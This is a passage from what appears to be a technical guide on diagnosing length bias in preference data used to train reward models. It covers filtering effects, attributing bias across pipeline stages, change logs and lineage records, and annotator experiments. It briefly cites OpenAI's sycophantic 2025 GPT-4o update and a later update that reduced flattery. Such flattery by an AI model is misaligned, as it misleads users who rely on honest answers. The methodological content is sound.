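Using one correction for every snapshot can be worse than using none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when two models share a calibration that does not suit both, the estimated difference between them can have the wrong sign with high apparent confidence. The same could happen with snapshots. Suppose a judge has s = 0.9 and α = 0.2 on the original pairs, where the true share is 50%. A filter then leaves harder pairs, on which s is still 0.9 but α is 0.3 and the true share is 48%. The judge chooses the longer response in 58.8% of these pairs. Applying the old correction gives (0.588 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 55%, so the true share seems to have risen by five points when it fell by two.

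### Changed labels and changed pairs

A filter can bias a dataset without changing any labels, so measuring its effect takes a further calculation. Suppose the longer response wins 500 of 1,000 pairs, and a filter keeps 90% of those pairs but only 70% of the pairs the shorter response wins. That leaves 450 pairs won by the longer response and 350 won by the shorter one, so the longer response now wins 450 / 800 = 56.25% of pairs.

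Every remaining label may be correct. If so, reference labels for the 800 surviving pairs would also favour the longer response 56.25% of the time, and a developer who compared the survivors only with their own reference labels would find no bias. But the reward model will have to score responses to the kinds of prompts that the filter removed, too. The reference share should therefore stay fixed at its value for the original pairs, and the developer can split the resulting bias into two parts:

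bias = (share in surviving pairs − reference share in surviving pairs) + (reference share in surviving pairs − reference share in original pairs).

The first bracketed expression measures bias from wrong labels, and the second measures bias from the change in the mix of pairs. In the worked example, the bias after filtering was 66 − 50 = 16 points. If the reference labels favour the longer response in 54% of the surviving pairs, 12 of those points come from wrong labels and 4 from the change in mix. Before filtering, wrong labels accounted for all 13 points of bias. The filter therefore reduced the bias from wrong labels by one point but increased the dataset's overall bias by three.

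This calculation needs reference labels on enough of the pairs that survive filtering. In Hu and colleagues' pipeline, the GPT-4 filter discarded nearly 60% of pairs and the human review discarded about half of the rest, so only about 100 of 500 reference pairs would have survived both. The developer can enlarge the sample by having the reference annotators label more of the surviving pairs.

The developer can also use the split to examine stages before any labelling. For instance, Hu and colleagues kept only the prompts on which a reward model scored GPT-4's answer clearly above their own model's. If that reward model favoured length, the filter may have selected prompts that suit long answers. The developer can test for this by comparing reference labels on pairs from the kept and discarded prompts.

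Filters can have very large effects on real preference data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* examined three methods that estimate how much each training pair would help on a target task, here science and coding, and keep the pairs with the highest estimates. The shorter response won in 40.3% of the full pool of about 155,000 human-labelled pairs. The table gives this share for the pairs each method kept.

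| Selection method | Keeping 10% of pairs | Keeping 90% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 41.7% |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 41.3% |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 40.1% |

Selecting pairs with TracIn doubled the share of wins for shorter responses without changing any labels. In a random tenth of the pairs, shorter responses won 39.9% of the time, so shrinking the dataset did not cause the shift. Whether the shift is a bias depends on how often shorter responses should win in the target task. It also does not explain why reward models trained on the selected tenths performed badly, because influence functions changed the share far less than TracIn but led to a slightly higher error on the test set.

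Selection can also favour long responses. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025), two selection strategies strongly favoured pairs in which the winning response was much longer than the losing one.

A lopsided filter does not always lead to a biased model, however. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, measured how 69 data-processing stages in 37 pipelines affected predictions about people, such as whether they would repay a loan. In pipelines that predicted who survived the Titanic, deleting passengers with missing information introduced bias between groups, while filling in the gaps did less harm. But in a pipeline that predicted reoffending, a filter that removed more men than women had almost no effect on the fairness of the predictions. (For that dataset, they compared racial groups, so they may not have tested the imbalance between the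 sexes.)

Some stages change both the labels and the set of pairs, as in the Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline of Liu and colleagues. The developer can separate the two effects by first computing the win share of the surviving pairs under their old labels. Suppose a stage discards pairs as in the filter example, and also switches the preferred response from the shorter to the longer in 40 of the surviving pairs. Discarding pairs raises the longer response's share from 50% to 56.25%, and relabelling then raises it to 490 / 800 = 61.25%. The stage contributes 11.25 points, of which 6.25 come from selection and 5 from relabelling.

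Unlike removing pairs, removing annotators keeps the pairs in the dataset but can change their majority labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who treats this step only as filtering could miss the changes to the labels.

### When the order of changes matters

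As in forecasting, a stage's contribution depends on the other stages. Suppose a developer makes two changes to a pipeline: the rubric now asks for complete answers, and annotators now see an AI model's suggested label. The developer tests every combination and finds these biases towards longer responses:

| | No AI suggestions | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 4 points | 7 points |
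| Edited rubric | 6 points | 15 points |

The rubric edit contributed 2 points if it came first and 8 if it came after the suggestions. The suggestions contributed 3 points if they came first and 9 if they came after the edit. Either way, the total is 11 points, which is 6 more than the sum of the two changes' separate effects, perhaps because the AI model treats a request for completeness as a request for length and the annotators follow its suggestions. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 is a real case in which several changes seem to have combined.

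Banks have the same difficulty when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how analysts commonly replace one input at a time and record how much the forecast changes. Here too, the amount attributed to each input depends on the order of replacement. Mei and Lin address this with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. In the rubric example, it assigns (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points to the edit and (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 points to the suggestions, which splits the extra 6 points equally between them.

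The average is a fair way to divide responsibility, but it does not predict the effect of undoing a change. Restoring the old rubric while keeping the suggestions would lower the bias by 8 points, from 15 to 7. Removing only the suggestions would lower it by 9. A developer deciding what to remove should use these figures but not add them, because undoing both changes would lower the bias by 11 points, not 17.

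Averaging over all orders can also include impossible ones. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, object that it can value synthetic data as if they existed before the data they were made from. In their experiments, ignoring such dependencies gave too much credit to redundant derived data and too little to useful original data. They sort contributions into groups that follow the pipeline's real order and average only within each group. *ShapleyPipe* (2025) instead gives each data-preparation step a separate value for every position it could occupy. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, the rubric edit and the AI suggestions belong in one group, since either could have come first. A filter that uses the resulting labels has to come afterwards, and its contribution is the change it made to the data it received.

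Biswas and Rajan's experiments show how much a stage's effect on bias can depend on the rest of the pipeline. They removed one stage at a time and compared the predictions. The same step for rescaling numbers favoured one group with one kind of classifier and the other group with another kind. In a pipeline for credit decisions, removing two processing steps together changed the gap between women and men by about 12 percentage points, but removing only the step they identified as the cause changed it by about 2.5 points.

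*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) applied the same bias test to saved versions of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, an open language model, after each stage of training. A bias towards harmless options barely changed until the developers trained the model on preference pairs, and then it jumped. A sister model went through the same sequence of stages, but its preference pairs ranked reasoning instead of chat responses, and it never acquired the bias. Testing the saved versions identified the stage where the bias appeared, but only the comparison with the sister model suggested that the data, and not the training method, were responsible.

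### Testing combinations

The developer can fill in a table like the one for the rubric and the suggestions by running a factorial test, which tries every combination of changes and assigns prompts to the combinations at random. With 1,000 pairs in each of the four cells, the average effect of the rubric edit has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The extra effect of combining the changes has a standard error of 3.2 points, so even a 6-point effect could be due to chance. Reducing that standard error to 1 point would take 10,000 pairs per cell, or 40,000 labels. The developer would need fewer labels if different annotators labelled the same pairs under every combination, because differences between pairs would then cancel.

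The number of combinations doubles with each additional change, so three changes need 8 combinations, six need 64 and ten need 1,024. For filters, aggregation rules and AI judges, each combination needs only computing time if the developer has saved the inputs. Each combination that involves people needs new labels, and at 1,000 labels per combination, six changes would require 64,000. It therefore makes sense to run the automated stages in every combination and reserve human labelling for the few changes that seem likely to interact.

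Mei and Lin suggest grouping related changes and averaging only over orders that keep each group together. With six changes in two groups of three, this reduces the number of runs from 64 to at most 28. They warn that this divides responsibility differently, and that analysts should choose the groups before seeing any results. Some combinations cannot run, for example when the prompt for an AI judge refers to criteria that exist only in the new rubric. In that case, the developer has to treat the two changes as one.

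A test that needs fewer runs removes each change in turn from the complete pipeline, so six changes take seven runs. It fails when either of two changes alone produces the same bias as both together. Suppose an AI judge and a filter both favour length, and the bias is 4 points without them and 10 points with either or both. Removing just one of them leaves the bias at 10 points, so both look harmless.

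Testing many attributes also produces false positives. A developer who checks 20 attributes at four stages makes 80 comparisons. If no stage has any effect and the comparisons are independent, about four of the 95% intervals will still exclude zero by chance, and the probability of at least one false positive is 98%. The simplest protection is to divide the usual 5% error rate by 80, which means ignoring any contribution smaller than about 3.4 standard errors. This strict threshold will miss some real effects.

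A developer with plenty of data can instead search for suspicious contributions in half of the prompts and test only those in the other half. If the search finds three suspicious contributions, the second half requires three comparisons instead of 80, and the threshold falls to about 2.4 standard errors. However, the reference labels' systematic errors affect both halves, so any false alarm they cause will appear in both.

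## Change logs and data lineage as evidence of cause

A change log is a dated record of each change to the pipeline, who made it and which data it affected. Data lineage is the recorded path of each data point from its source through every stage. To find out what effect a rubric edit had, a developer has to know which labels annotators made under the old rubric and which under the new one. Without these records, a developer can easily blame an annotator for an effect of the rubric.

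### Two annotators and one rubric edit

Suppose two annotators each choose the longer response in 50% of pairs before a rubric edit and in 60% after it, and differ only in when they did most of their work.

| | Before the edit | After the edit | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 50 of 100 (50%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| Second annotator | 450 of 900 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |

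In the totals, the first annotator seems to favour length by eight points more than the second. The gap is 3.6 standard errors wide, so a significance test would rule out chance, but the gap disappears when the developer splits the labels at the edit date. An error model that gives each annotator one fixed set of error rates would also wrongly attribute the gap to a difference between the annotators.

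Pooling can also hide a real difference. If the first annotator had chosen the longer response 42% of the time before the edit and 52% after it, their total would be 42 + 468 = 510. This would equal the second annotator's total, even though the first annotator would have chosen the longer response eight percentage points less often in both periods.

Knowing the date of the edit, the developer can also estimate its effect as 10 points, the rise in each annotator's share. The average of the two rises has a standard error of 3.7 points, because each rise depends on a group of only 100 labels. The standard error would be 2.2 points if both annotators had labelled 500 pairs before the edit and 500 after. If the first annotator had worked only after the edit and the second only before it, the developer could not separate the effect of the rubric edit from the difference between the annotators,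 even with a perfect log.

### What to record for each label

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Annotator | A permanent identifier, and the vendor they work for |
| Time | When the annotator submitted the label |
| Rubric | The exact version the annotator saw |
| Interface | The software version, which response was on the left, and any option selected by default |
| AI suggestion | Whether the annotator saw one, and what it was |
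| Model and prompt | The version of each model that wrote a response, suggested a label or judged the pair, with its full prompt |
| Filter | Whether each filter kept the pair, and the rule or score behind the decision |
| Training run | Every reward model trained on the label |

The timestamp should record when each label was made. According to Lambert, vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches, so a batch that arrives on Friday can contain labels made before and after a Wednesday edit. As with annotator identifiers, all these fields must be kept through aggregation and filtering.

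Software should fill in a change log's fields from the settings actually in use, because people write down the changes they meant to make. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two of its settings, and unintentionally shortened it at a third, Extended. It restored the Extended setting on 4 February. A log of intended changes would not have explained any decline in the quality of Extended answers during those weeks.

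### One rubric edit in PROV

PROV is a general format for lineage records that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published in 2013. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three basic categories. Entities are things, such as a document or a dataset. Activities use entities and generate new ones. Agents are the people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility for an activity. An activity can also follow a plan, or set of instructions, and a rubric fits this description well.

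Suppose a policy lead edits a rubric on 10 March, and annotator 17 labels pair 812 under the new version two days later. The developer could record this in PROV as follows.

| Item | Relation | Linked item |
|---|---|---|
| edit 1 (activity) | used | rubric 1 (entity) |
| edit 1 | wasAssociatedWith | policy lead (agent) |
| rubric 2 (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | edit 1, at 14:00 on 10 March |
| rubric 2 | wasRevisionOf | rubric 1 |
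| labelling 812 (activity) | used | pair 812 (entity) |
| labelling 812 | wasAssociatedWith | annotator 17 (agent), with rubric 2 as the plan |
| label 812 (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | labelling 812, at 09:30 on 12 March |

If a filter later removes the label, the developer can add a wasInvalidatedBy relation, which the Python library prov supports, and attach the reason. To save space, the developer can use one record for a collection of labels if they all share the same rubric, interface and other conditions.

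Following these links backwards from a reward model identifies every label it was trained on and the rubric used for each. This is more reliable than sorting labels by date, because an annotator who left the old page open might still be using rubric 1 on 11 March. If a tenth of the labels dated after the edit came from the old rubric, a true effect of 10 points would look like 9.

Gil and Miles's example shows how much such a record can help an investigation. A blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart. From the lineage, she learns who made the chart, from which dataset and in which steps, and she finds nothing wrong with the steps. She then opens the dataset and sees that data from one postal area are missing. The lineage helps her narrow the search, but she has to examine the data to find the fault.

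The record for pair 812 has the same limitation. It shows that annotator 17 was working under rubric 2, but the annotator may have ignored the edit, or might have chosen the same response under rubric 1. PROV also permits a developer to record that one dataset is a revision of another without including the people, instructions and times, which would make the record nearly useless for tracing bias.

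### Datasheets and public version histories

Published documentation is usually much coarser than this. The best-known format is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). Standard Intelligence's *Dataset documentation* lists the datasheet's seven sections: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and cleaning, uses, distribution, and maintenance. A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, so it could mention that the rubric changed in March without showing which labels came before the change.

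Open preference datasets have a similar gap. Wang and colleagues document HelpSteer3's vendors, rubric and aggregation rule, but this general description does not link a particular label to its annotator, date and rubric version. Lambert notes that vendors' default contracts often prohibit releasing the data, so some teams could not publish more even if they wanted to.

Changes to the instructions behind a model are sometimes easier to trace than changes to the labels. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the company would post new versions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The release notes list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The version announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) has its own dated web address.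 Anyone can therefore compare two versions line by line. Mowshowitz did so for the October revision in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found many passages moved or reworded, but judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

The dates of these revisions are weak evidence about training data. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec usually describes behaviour the company expects zero to three months later, that training may lag behind the Spec, and that the Spec is not a full account of how OpenAI trains its models. The Spec is also not the rubric that annotators see.

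Sometimes a model's behaviour changes before the text does. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but OpenAI says that its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning. The August 2026 update removed guidance for models that predate this kind of reasoning. Someone who matched deleted rules to later behaviour could easily mistake the effect for the cause. The risk is greatest for attributes such as length, because the October revision dropped most of the style rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

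### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires a provider's data practices to cover annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation, as well as the assumptions about what the data measure. For preference data, those assumptions would presumably include whether annotators apply the designers' standard or report their own tastes.

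Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias, but only for bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A bias towards long answers would usually fall outside this duty. The article does not require a log entry for each label. The technical documentation described in the European Commission's *Annex IV* must include labelling procedures, the provenance of the data and relevant changes to the system over its lifetime. It must also include dated and signed test reports, but labels need not be dated or signed. A provider could probably meet all these requirements without being able to say which version of the rubric was used for a given label.

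These rules do not apply yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed the high-risk obligations (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

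A chatbot that is not a high-risk system falls outside Article 10. The general-purpose model behind it comes under separate rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice fill in a documentation form. According to a copy from the compliance company Dastra, they describe the methods and resources used to annotate data. The copy's sample answer mentions training on human preferences. Signatories must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model's release, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These versions amount to a basic change log, but the public may never see them. IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* explains that companies provide the items meant for regulators only when asked.

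### Comparing labels before and after an edit

A log records what changed and when, but not whether the change had an effect. To find that out, the developer has to compare labels made with and without the change. The simplest way is to compare each annotator's labels from before and after it, as in the two-annotator example, but this doesn't separate the effect of the change from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

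Simultaneous changes are common. Releasebot, a website that collects companies' release notes, has two entries dated 29 October 2026 in its *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. One is the revision of the Model Spec, and the other is an update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT that made responses more concise and less flattering. If flattery fell that week, the dates alone would not show which change, if either, was responsible.

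The mix of prompts can change too. Suppose the longer response wins 50% of chat pairs and 70% of coding pairs under either rubric. If coding makes up 20% of the prompts before the edit and 50% after it, the longer response's overall win rate rises from 54% to 60% even though the edit had no effect. Comparing win rates within each prompt type removes this error, if the log records prompt type. The responses may also change. Lambert explains that teams prefer to collect labels on responses from their current models, so a new model version between batches changes the kind of pair being labelled.

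Annotators' habits may already be shifting before the edit. Lambert writes that in a typical six-week contract, the first weeks are for calibration, while the developer and vendor are still adjusting the work. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 50% of comparisons in week one, and that share rises by one point a week to 55% in week six. An edit after week three would seem to add three points, since the average is 51% before it and 54% after. A weekly plot would show that the rise began before the edit and did not speed up after it. Teams also expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality, so the early labels that remain are a selected group. The comparison should use the data from before this filtering.

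Developers tend to edit a rubric when something looks wrong, so the timing of edits is rarely random. Suppose the true share is always 55%, and the developer estimates it each week from 400 labels, with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the developer edits the rubric after any week above 58%, the next week's figure will average 55%, and a useless edit will seem to have lowered the share by more than three points. Waiting for several high weeks before editing reduces this problem.

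The reference labels also have to stay the same. OpenAI reports that successive models follow the Spec better, but acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer policies. Similarly, annotators who correctly followed the old rubric may look biased against long answers if the reference labels follow a new rubric that asks for more complete ones.

### Introducing an edit in stages

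A developer can guard against many of these problems by giving the new rubric to some annotators before others. The later group shows what would have happened without the edit. Suppose the first group switches at the start of week 3 and the second at the start of week 5, with these shares of wins for the longer response:

| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (new rubric from week 3) | 52% | 60% | +8 points |
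| Second group (still on the old rubric) | 50% | 53% | +3 points |

The estimated effect of the edit is 8 − 3 = 5 points. If both groups draw their pairs from the same queue, a new model or a shift towards coding prompts should affect them equally and cancel out. With 2,500 independent labels in each cell, the estimate has a standard error of 2 points. When the second group switches in week 5, the developer can check whether its share also rises about 5 points more than the first group's, although the first group may still be adjusting to the rubric.

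This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the edit. Assigning annotators to groups at random makes that more plausible. If the groups are two vendors, a change at only one of them, such as a new training course, will look like an effect of the rubric. If annotators discuss the new rubric across the two groups or share a supervisor, the second group may start following it early, and the estimate will be too low.

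A change log sometimes shows that an update reached only some users, which leaves the others as an unplanned comparison group. The GPT-6 update of 29 October applied to ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, while the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. If flattery fell by ten points in the first group and hardly at all in the second, the update would be a more likely cause than anything that affected every plan. Plus and Pro users probably ask different questions from other users, so the developer should compare how much flattery changed in each group, rather than how much there was.

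### Relabelling anchor items

Anchor items remove differences in prompts and responses because the pairs stay the same. Some annotators still have to label them twice under the old rubric to show how much answers change on a second pass without a change of rubric.

Selecting anchor items by their first labels can make a new rubric appear to have an effect it doesn't have. For example, a developer worried about length might pick pairs in which the shorter response originally won, to see whether the new rubric overturns them. But if annotators change their minds on 10% of pairs whenever they see them again, a tenth of these labels will switch to the longer response and none can switch the other way. The longer response's win rate on these pairs will then rise by ten points even if the rubric has no effect. Choosing anchor items at random, without regard to their first labels, avoids this.

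Anchor items also go out of date. A request for complete answers may barely change judgements of old pairs in which both responses are short, but greatly change judgements of pairs from a newer model that sometimes writes at length. And because the pairs are fixed, anchor items can't be used to detect an edit's effect on earlier stages. If the people who write prompts also received the new rubric, they may have started asking questions that call for longer answers.

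### Reversing an edit

The developer can also restore the old rubric and see whether the bias goes away. If the longer response's share rises from 50% to 60% after the edit and returns to 51% after its reversal, a steady trend cannot explain the pattern, and another cause would have to coincide with both changes. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. A fall in flags after the withdrawal, with nothing else changed, would have been good evidence that the new version caused the increase. But in an emergency, developers often undo several changes at once, and then the reversal cannot show which one mattered.

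Repeated reversals are stronger evidence. Suppose a developer randomly assigns the new rubric to five of ten weeks and the old one to the rest. There are 252 ways to choose the five weeks, so if the rubric had no effect, the chance that the new rubric's weeks would have the five highest shares is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

An edit's effects can outlast the edit, though. Annotators may keep looking for completeness after the instruction is removed, which would make the old rubric appear as biased as the new one. Giving the old rubric to newly recruited annotators can test for this. The effect can also persist through a reward model trained on labels from the new rubric, if the developer still uses that model to suggest labels or filter pairs after restoring the old rubric. Before concluding that the edit was harmless, the developer would have to use the lineage record to find and withdraw every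 model trained on those labels.

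## Experiments on people who label: instructions, formats and AI suggestions

An experiment that varies one labelling condition and holds the rest constant can isolate a cause that a change log cannot. Researchers have run such experiments on instructions, response formats and AI suggestions. Few of these experiments used preference pairs, so their effect sizes may not carry over to a preference pipeline.

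### Examples in the instructions

Annotation instructions usually contain examples, and annotators tend to copy them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most of them made up of questions that crowdworkers had written. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instruction examples. On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected items. In a dataset of questions about the duration of events, all three examples used the phrase "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions that crowdworkers wrote.

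Parmar and colleagues checked whether people repeat a phrase simply because the task calls for it. They asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without the examples in the instructions. For one task, "how long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with the examples and 38% of those written without them. For the other, "what is the name" appeared in 32% with the examples and 8% without.

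The percentages are consistent with 50 questions per condition, which would give the 30-point difference a standard error of about 10 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because each student wrote several questions. If the same students answered both versions, some may have remembered the examples while writing without them, which would make the measured effect too small. Instructions also can't be the only influence on the questions, because in one dataset the main pattern from the instructions appeared in 74% of the training questions but only 21% of the test questions.

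The copied patterns affected models trained on the data. A small language model trained only on questions with the main pattern averaged 55.9 on test questions with that pattern and 42.2 on those without it. Training on all the questions narrowed this gap from about 14 points to 4.

These results apply most directly to annotators who write prompts. It is less certain whether they apply to annotators who judge responses. If the longer response wins in every example in a rubric, annotators might learn to favour length. A developer could test this by giving a random half of the annotators a version with balanced examples.

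### Criteria that shift during grading

Annotators can also change their standards while the written instructions stay the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's answers. They chose criteria, graded answers as good or bad, and thought aloud for up to 40 minutes. In the default task, the model had to list up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet.

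Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's output. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any answer containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to accept answers in which most entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent grading does not prove that someone's standards have stayed the same.

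Drift of this kind can create a length bias even when the criterion is unrelated to length. Suppose each entity in a list has a 90% chance of being a proper noun. Under the strict rule that every entity must be a proper noun, a list of one passes 90% of the time and a list of three only 73%. If the annotator starts to accept three-entity lists with at least two proper nouns, the longer list passes 97% of the time. The change log would not record this shift, because the written rubric stays the same.

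The study had no control group and did not measure how many grades the drift affected. Its participants also set their own criteria, whereas hired annotators usually receive a fixed rubric that they still have to interpret. A developer can check for drift by giving each annotator the pairs in a different random order and comparing early labels with late ones.

### Recent experiments on rubric edits

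Two experiments from 2026 measured the effect of rubric edits with larger samples and better controls, but on AI judges instead of people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed set of existing human scores, for school essays and answers to instructions, with scores from two AI judges that received edited rubrics. Examples and extra context tended to raise the judges' agreement with people, while more complex criteria tended to lower it.

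The same edit could make one judge agree more with human scores and another agree less. When the judges scored word choice in one set of essays, adding three example essays and extra context raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.547 to 0.507. Developers should therefore retest an edit before using it with a different judge.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to improve rubrics by clarifying the clauses that judges disagreed about. Five AI judges from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and casual dialogues. A language model rewrote 23 of the most disputed clauses across the three datasets. As a control, it rewrote 23 other clauses in the same way, so any effect of rewriting in general would appear in both sets.

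On the summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with one another from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the control edits, agreement was 0.572. The judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve, as their rank correlation with the experts' ratings changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim set in advance.

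A developer who looked only at agreement between judges would have counted the edit to the summary rubric as an improvement. Neither experiment measured whether an edit favoured longer or more agreeable responses. A developer could check this by having people and AI judges label anchor items separately.

### Rating responses or choosing between them

An annotator can score each response separately or choose the better of two. Datasets that use different formats usually also contain different prompts and responses, which makes the formats hard to compare. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, avoided this problem by collecting both kinds of label for the same pairs. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose between the two responses on the scale used in HelpSteer3, which has no zero.

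The two formats mostly gave consistent results. The strength and direction of annotators' preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases.

A minor attribute could easily decide a near-tie, and this could bias the preference data. About 27% of pairs had equal ratings, so roughly 12% of all pairs had a winner only because annotators had to choose. If the longer response won 70% of those pairs and half of the other pairs with a winner, its overall win share would be about 53%, and the helpfulness ratings would not show the extra three percentage points.

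The ratings also help to explain an apparent position bias. The second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%. The second response also had the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for the first. This preference was therefore present before annotators made a choice, which suggests that the choice format did not cause it. Perhaps stronger models wrote more of the second responses, or annotators favour whatever they read last. Randomly swapping the order would distinguish between these explanations.

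However, annotators always gave their ratings before their preferences, and may have chosen the response they had just rated higher. This could make the formats look more alike than if separate groups had used them. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign some annotators only to rate and others only to choose.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of label. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench. The one trained on preferences scored 92.7% when the training loss gave more weight to stronger preferences, but 91.5% when it ignored their strength. Ignoring preference strength therefore lowered the score more than switching from ratings to preferences did. These scores do not show whether the two formats produced the same biases.

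### Accepting or correcting an AI's suggestion

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how 2,784 US crowdworkers reviewed suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested greenhouse gas emissions figure, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they could control the errors.

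They randomly varied three conditions, which gave eight groups:

- Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct. For each participant, they calculated undercorrection (the share of wrong suggestions accepted) and overcorrection (the share of correct suggestions rejected).

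Participants who had to enter a correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. A preference pipeline could similarly discourage rejection if annotators had to write a justification only when they rejected the AI's choice. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

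The first three suggestions had no clear effect on later answers, and neither did the bonus. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Another likely reason is that participants lacked knowledge that extra pay could not give them. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain the difference.

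The sceptics' advantage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose sceptics accept 25% of wrong suggestions and reject 30% of correct ones, while enthusiasts accept 40% and reject 20%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, sceptics are right 73% of the time and enthusiasts 69%. If only one in ten is wrong, sceptics are right about 71% of the time and enthusiasts 78%. Hiring sceptical annotators could therefore make the labels worse when the AI is usually right.

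### From emissions tables to preferences

An emissions table has a correct answer, so the researchers could tell when a participant had been too trusting or too suspicious. An annotator who rejects the AI's choice in a preference pair may simply have different tastes, so undercorrection and overcorrection can be defined only relative to reference labels.

With such labels, a developer can work out how much of the AI's bias remains after human review. Suppose the AI's suggestions compare with the reference labels as follows.

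| Reference label | AI suggests longer | AI suggests shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 46% of pairs | 4% |
| Shorter response is better | 12% | 38% |

The AI chooses the longer response in 58% of pairs when the correct share is 50%, a bias of 8 points. If reviewers accept 40% of the wrong suggestions and reject 10% of the correct ones, the longer response's final share is

0.9 × 46 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.1 × 38 = 52.4%.

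Review has cut the bias from 8 points to 2.4. Suppose the reviewers also prefer long responses, and accept 50% of the suggestions that wrongly favour the longer response but only 10% of those that wrongly favour the shorter one. They still accept 40% of wrong suggestions overall, but the remaining bias doubles to 4.8 points. A developer should therefore measure undercorrection separately for each direction.

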